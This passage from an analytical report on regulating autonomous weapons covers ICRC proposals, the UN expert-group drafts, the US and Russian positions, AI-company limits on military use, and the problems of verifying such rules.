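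Jamming is another reason for autonomy. CSIS points out that most drones become useless when they lose contact with their operators. A rule that a person must approve every shot would therefore disarm drones when the enemy was jamming most heavily. Remote control also takes a lot of labour, since a Ukrainian or Russian drone strike typically involves three to six people. Last-mile guidance solves part of the jamming problem with less risk, but it cannot help if jamming begins before the pilot has picked a target.

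CSIS also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. This is a good reason to run more trials, but CSIS recommends holding them at American training sites, which doesn't require fielding weapons before they pass their tests.

Refusing good advice from software can also lead to civilian deaths. The Harvard group describes software that looks for civilians entering a strike area or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack. Other software could compare target records with public maps to find outdated intelligence, as some targeting experts proposed after Minab. If human planners alone would hit 50 wrong targets in 1,000 strikes, and warning software would catch 20 of them, then every 1,000 strikes made without the software would include 20 avoidable mistakes.

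Militaries could reasonably adopt warning software on less evidence than software that nominates targets, because a false warning delays or prevents a strike, while a false nomination can cause one. However, planners may take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike, which would be an error of omission. No public trial shows how many outdated target labels such software would find.

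Some advocates of tighter rules accept part of this argument. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says there is a serious case for military autonomy because of its speed and scale, but warns that trained systems behave unpredictably outside their training conditions.

### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

In Kuntz's account of the debate, realists want AI's speed and precision, liberals fear that speed will cause unwanted escalation, and humanitarians doubt that autonomous weapons will be precise. She argues that reconciling their insights requires better measurement, though this may not resolve all their differences.

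Measurement could settle several of the factual disputes, such as whether a system makes fewer errors than trained soldiers, whether reviewers catch more errors when they see the sources, and how far ahead other countries are. The urgency of CSIS's case depends partly on the last question, but CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

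David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that safeguards designed for fighting insurgents would suit a war with China, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon says in its plan for reducing civilian harm that the plan's methods work for both kinds of war. An exercise with thousands of targets could show how much the safeguards slow a force down.

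Suppose the exercise showed that full checks would prevent 20 wrong attacks but let 50 more landing craft reach the shore. The checks would be worthwhile only to someone who thought one wrong attack was worse than 2.5 landing craft getting through. A government defending an island and a human rights lawyer could accept every number from the exercise and still disagree about whether the checks were worthwhile.

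## What arms-control writers, states and AI companies want to restrict

An army can adopt expiry dates, realistic tests and limits on its weapons without consulting anyone, and it can drop them just as easily. Arms control would make some of these restrictions binding on both the army and its enemies. Most proposals build on international humanitarian law, which governs how states and armed groups fight. That law already covers autonomous weapons, but states disagree about whether they need new rules for a weapon whose user doesn't know exactly what it will hit.

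### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war, has a detailed plan. A paper by the ICRC (2026) says that the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to stop the least acceptable ones. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) derives two bans and several limits from three existing duties:

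- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

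A pilot about to bomb a particular bridge can apply all three to that bridge, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger it, or exactly where and when. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make anywhere in the area while it is active. This is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

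The first ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to "blind firing". It is particularly concerned about software that keeps learning after activation, and about complex swarms whose behaviour arises from many machines reacting to one another. It says a commander would know only the probabilities of what such a swarm might do, and considers that too little to direct the weapons or limit their effects.

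Even an ordinary classifier or an artillery shell can be predicted only in probabilities, so the ban needs a test for when those probabilities are good enough. The ICRC gives no number. An average error rate would be a poor test. In the earlier example of 200 attacks, independent errors and a shared flaw in haze both gave an average of four wrong attacks, but a commander could plan around only the independent errors. A workable test would therefore have to cover the number of wrong attacks on the worst plausible day and the conditions in which the error rate was measured.

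The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to attack people. The ICRC objects to these weapons because a person's legal status depends on context and can change in seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may lose that protection. States also disagree about the white flag, which some treat as surrender and others as a request to talk. More training images would help with the first case but not much with the other two, which depend on a person's intention and on a disputed rule.

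### Limits on targets, area and time

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under these limits:

| Proposed limit | Main duties it supports | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Distinction | Hitting an object that has gone back to civilian use |
| Only situations without civilians or civilian objects | Distinction, proportionality | False positives that hit civilians, and harm to bystanders |
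| Short duration, small area, few strikes | All three | Relying on a legal assessment that is out of date |
| Supervision, with a way to intervene and switch off | Precautions | Repeating an error after someone has noticed it |

The target limit addresses a problem that even a perfect classifier would have. If an army borrows a civilian lorry to move troops for two hours a day, the lorry is a lawful target only during those two hours. If software always recognised the lorry but found it at a random time of day, it would be a civilian vehicle 92% of the time. A tank doesn't change status like this. It is also easier to tell from civilian objects, although camouflage and decoys can reduce that advantage.

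Limits on area and time reduce the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters. If two civilian vehicles an hour pass through the area and the software wrongly flags 2% of them, the chance of at least one false flag is about 2% in half an hour and 33% in ten hours. With ten times the traffic, ten hours would produce an average of four false flags. The limits also cap the damage from an unforeseen fault, which Scharre calls operational risk.

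Proportionality is harder to turn into a weapon setting because the value of destroying a radar changes during a battle. Many governments want to weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than each strike separately. The ICRC accepts this for several strikes on one composite objective, such as an air-defence network, but not for unrelated targets that a weapon finds during a long patrol.

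The ICRC says the legal duty to take precautions may rule out an autonomous weapon if a commander could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene or warn civilians.

The ICRC says its proposed limits reflect present practice, since most autonomous weapons attack objects, under supervision, in places without civilians. That description fits ship defences and radar-hunting drones. The limits would be much more restrictive for an army that wanted software to search roads for supply lorries by itself. The limit on civilian presence would prohibit this on almost any road still open to traffic.

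### Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots

Campaign groups want most of the same restrictions, with more emphasis on making them binding. In Human Rights Watch's statement of 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the lawyer Bonnie Docherty asked states to ensure that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission. She also asked for provisions against bias, a ban on weapons that target people, and references to human rights law. Those references would matter outside war. The ICRC warns that police forces could acquire anti-personnel weapons, and notes that human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

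Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, objects to the legal status of the testing rules in the United Nations draft. The draft listed them as things states "should" do in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposes deleting the wording about additional obligations so that the rules become obligations themselves. A state that skipped realistic tests would then be breaking the law, not just ignoring advice.

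### What the UN drafts require

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked through successive drafts by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the text, states should also restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission through real-time learning. Before fielding a weapon, they should test it, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators.

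Under one clause of the draft, states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The clause sets no standard, such as how many wrong recommendations an operator must catch. It also applies only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Automation bias can affect people who supervise such weapons or decide to activate them. But the experiments with cadets and the public studied people reviewing a recommendation, and the draft does not cover software that leaves the decision to a person.

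The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a July 2026 version of the draft that required the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This version dropped the December draft's restriction to military targets and did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC proposed wording for both provisions but still urged states to start negotiating from the draft.

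The text became weaker in the last week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records the chair acknowledging that some delegations did not regard the terms in the predictability paragraph as agreed legal language. He tried to keep that paragraph by explaining the terms, but he removed another on manufacturing and related issues because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have diluted existing law. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

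The group made more cuts before adopting its report on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames a few governments, including Russia and the United States, for demanding changes to passages that had broad support.

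According to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the idea, but it is a weaker requirement than reliability. A commander could understand that a classifier finds 70% of targets in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, but that knowledge would not make the weapon more reliable.

### The American and Russian positions and the November decision

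Russia gave its view the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's November conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with that law, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria did not respond to these points directly, but said that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

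Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the convention (about 55% of its members), but there was no consensus.

On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to begin developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to both countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, emphasizes Russia, which blocked formal negotiations.

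A year earlier, Liu (2025) had written in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the experts might fail to agree and that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The experts did agree, partly by removing what some states disliked, but Liu was right about the timing of negotiations.

The September session suggests that leaving the legal force open does not make states more willing to accept stricter wording, even though they could still refuse to be bound by it. Turkey put on record that even the nonbinding report must not become the basis for a treaty, and listed paragraphs in which it read "must" as referring only to obligations a state already had. Governments that expect a text to become law will probably fight over its wording while it is still nonbinding.

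If the convention stays deadlocked, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A treaty without the main military powers could still discourage manufacturers and their customers, but it would not bind the countries most likely to deploy these weapons in large numbers.

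### Human control of nuclear weapons

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House.

The statement reserves judgement for people but still allows software to detect a supposed attack, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options, provided that a person gives the order. If Petrov had believed the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and his superiors had launched, the launch would have met this standard. The statement is also a political commitment with no inspections, and it does not include Russia. It is still valuable because it rules out the most dangerous arrangement while giving up almost nothing militarily, since neither president wanted to hand over the decision.

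### Restrictions from AI companies and engineers

Engineers sought limits before most governments did. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, which shows that a company's own policy guarantees little.

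When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its Claude models, the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February 2026 that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but needed safeguards that did not yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the AI systems more reliable.

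Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote the same day that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted access for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

Amodei made a claim about prediction, which better test results could overturn, while Parnell's point was about who has the authority to decide, so the two statements hardly disagree about reliability. An elected government has more right than a supplier to set military policy, but a manufacturer that believes its product will fail in a certain use has good reason not to sell it for that use.

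The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both courts ruled on the government's treatment of the company, and neither decided whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

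OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute reached its peak. It published contract language that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, which weakens the restriction. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. That may be the more effective restriction, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre.

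Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that governments should bar generative AI, including language models, from controlling or guiding weapons. She wants this to be a general rule, not a restriction set in separate contracts. Her main reason for the ban is that these models hallucinate, and a hallucination in a weapon can kill civilians or friendly troops.

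Her premise still holds, although error rates have fallen a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 still answers about 12% of questions wrong on a hard factual test, which would be a terrible error rate for a missile. The proposal is also easier to apply than a ban on "unpredictable" weapons, because engineers can usually tell whether a system contains a language model. But it would not cover the image classifiers that mistook clouds for school buses. If "control" means steering or firing, it would not have covered the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo either, because people ordered the boarding.

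### Disputed definitions and verification

A treaty has to say which weapons it covers, and talks in Geneva made some progress on a definition. According to the chair, in a United Nations transcript, the working definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. The group considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. Under this definition, a manufacturer couldn't avoid the rules by marketing an autonomous drone as a piloted one.

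A software update can change what a drone can do without altering anything an inspector could see. Inspectors might find the change by reading the code, but Turkey insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Other states with a weapons industry would probably object too, because an enemy who learned how a classifier works could design camouflage to defeat it.

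Inspectors could test a weapon without seeing its code, but even 300 trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 1% for that version in those conditions. Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of the software and later check that a weapon in the field still carried the same software, but few armies would let foreigners open their weapons in wartime. The December draft instead relied on each state to investigate its own incidents.

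Outsiders can check some limits more easily than others. A drone's fuel or battery restricts how long it can search, and repeated strikes on lorries far from any military position would be evidence of a breach even if nobody saw the code. It would still be difficult to prove that software, not a pilot, chose those lorries.

### The incentive to defect

A government may also fear that its rival will cheat. In a simple model, two rivals each get 3 if both keep to the limits and 1 if neither does. A state that cheats alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Without verification, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

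If the rival detects cheating with probability *q* and then abandons the limits too, cheating is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q* on average. When *q* is above one third, this is less than the 3 that each side gets if both keep the limits, so imperfect verification can be enough to deter cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, *q* would have to exceed about 78%. A treaty is therefore most likely to last where the forbidden weapon gives only a modest advantage.

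The history of landmines supports both sides. The ICRC says the 1997 ban vastly reduced the number of victims, but that mines haven't been completely eliminated because military powers are reluctant to disarm before their adversaries do. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The ICRC has a better precedent in the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before anyone had used them in battle. That precedent fits autonomous weapons that target people better than autonomous weapons in general, since one autonomous weapon, the Harpy, has been in service for decades.

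Armies also have selfish reasons to accept some limits. A weapon that can't be stopped may hit its owner's forces, as the Patriot did. Instead of requiring that operators be able to switch a weapon off, the December draft allowed a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, which can use a timer and so work even when the radio link is jammed.

### Software that only recommends

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the best-documented errors of the Iran war, because people approved the strike on the Minab school and prepared to board the Chinese ship. The ICRC's proposal expressly excludes decision-support systems, which the ICRC addressed in a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General.

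A commander who uses software such as Maven must still, by law, do everything feasible to verify a target, even if the software recommended it. But this duty provides little guidance on how many targets one reviewer may handle in an hour or how old a database entry may be.

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could make this problem worse. An army that wanted to avoid the limits on area, time and targets could add an approval button and argue that its weapon was no longer autonomous. An operator who had two seconds and saw only a label would catch very few errors. Negotiators could discourage this by defining what counts as human intervention, for example by requiring that the person see the evidence and have time to reject the target. The same standard could apply to Maven or Lavender.
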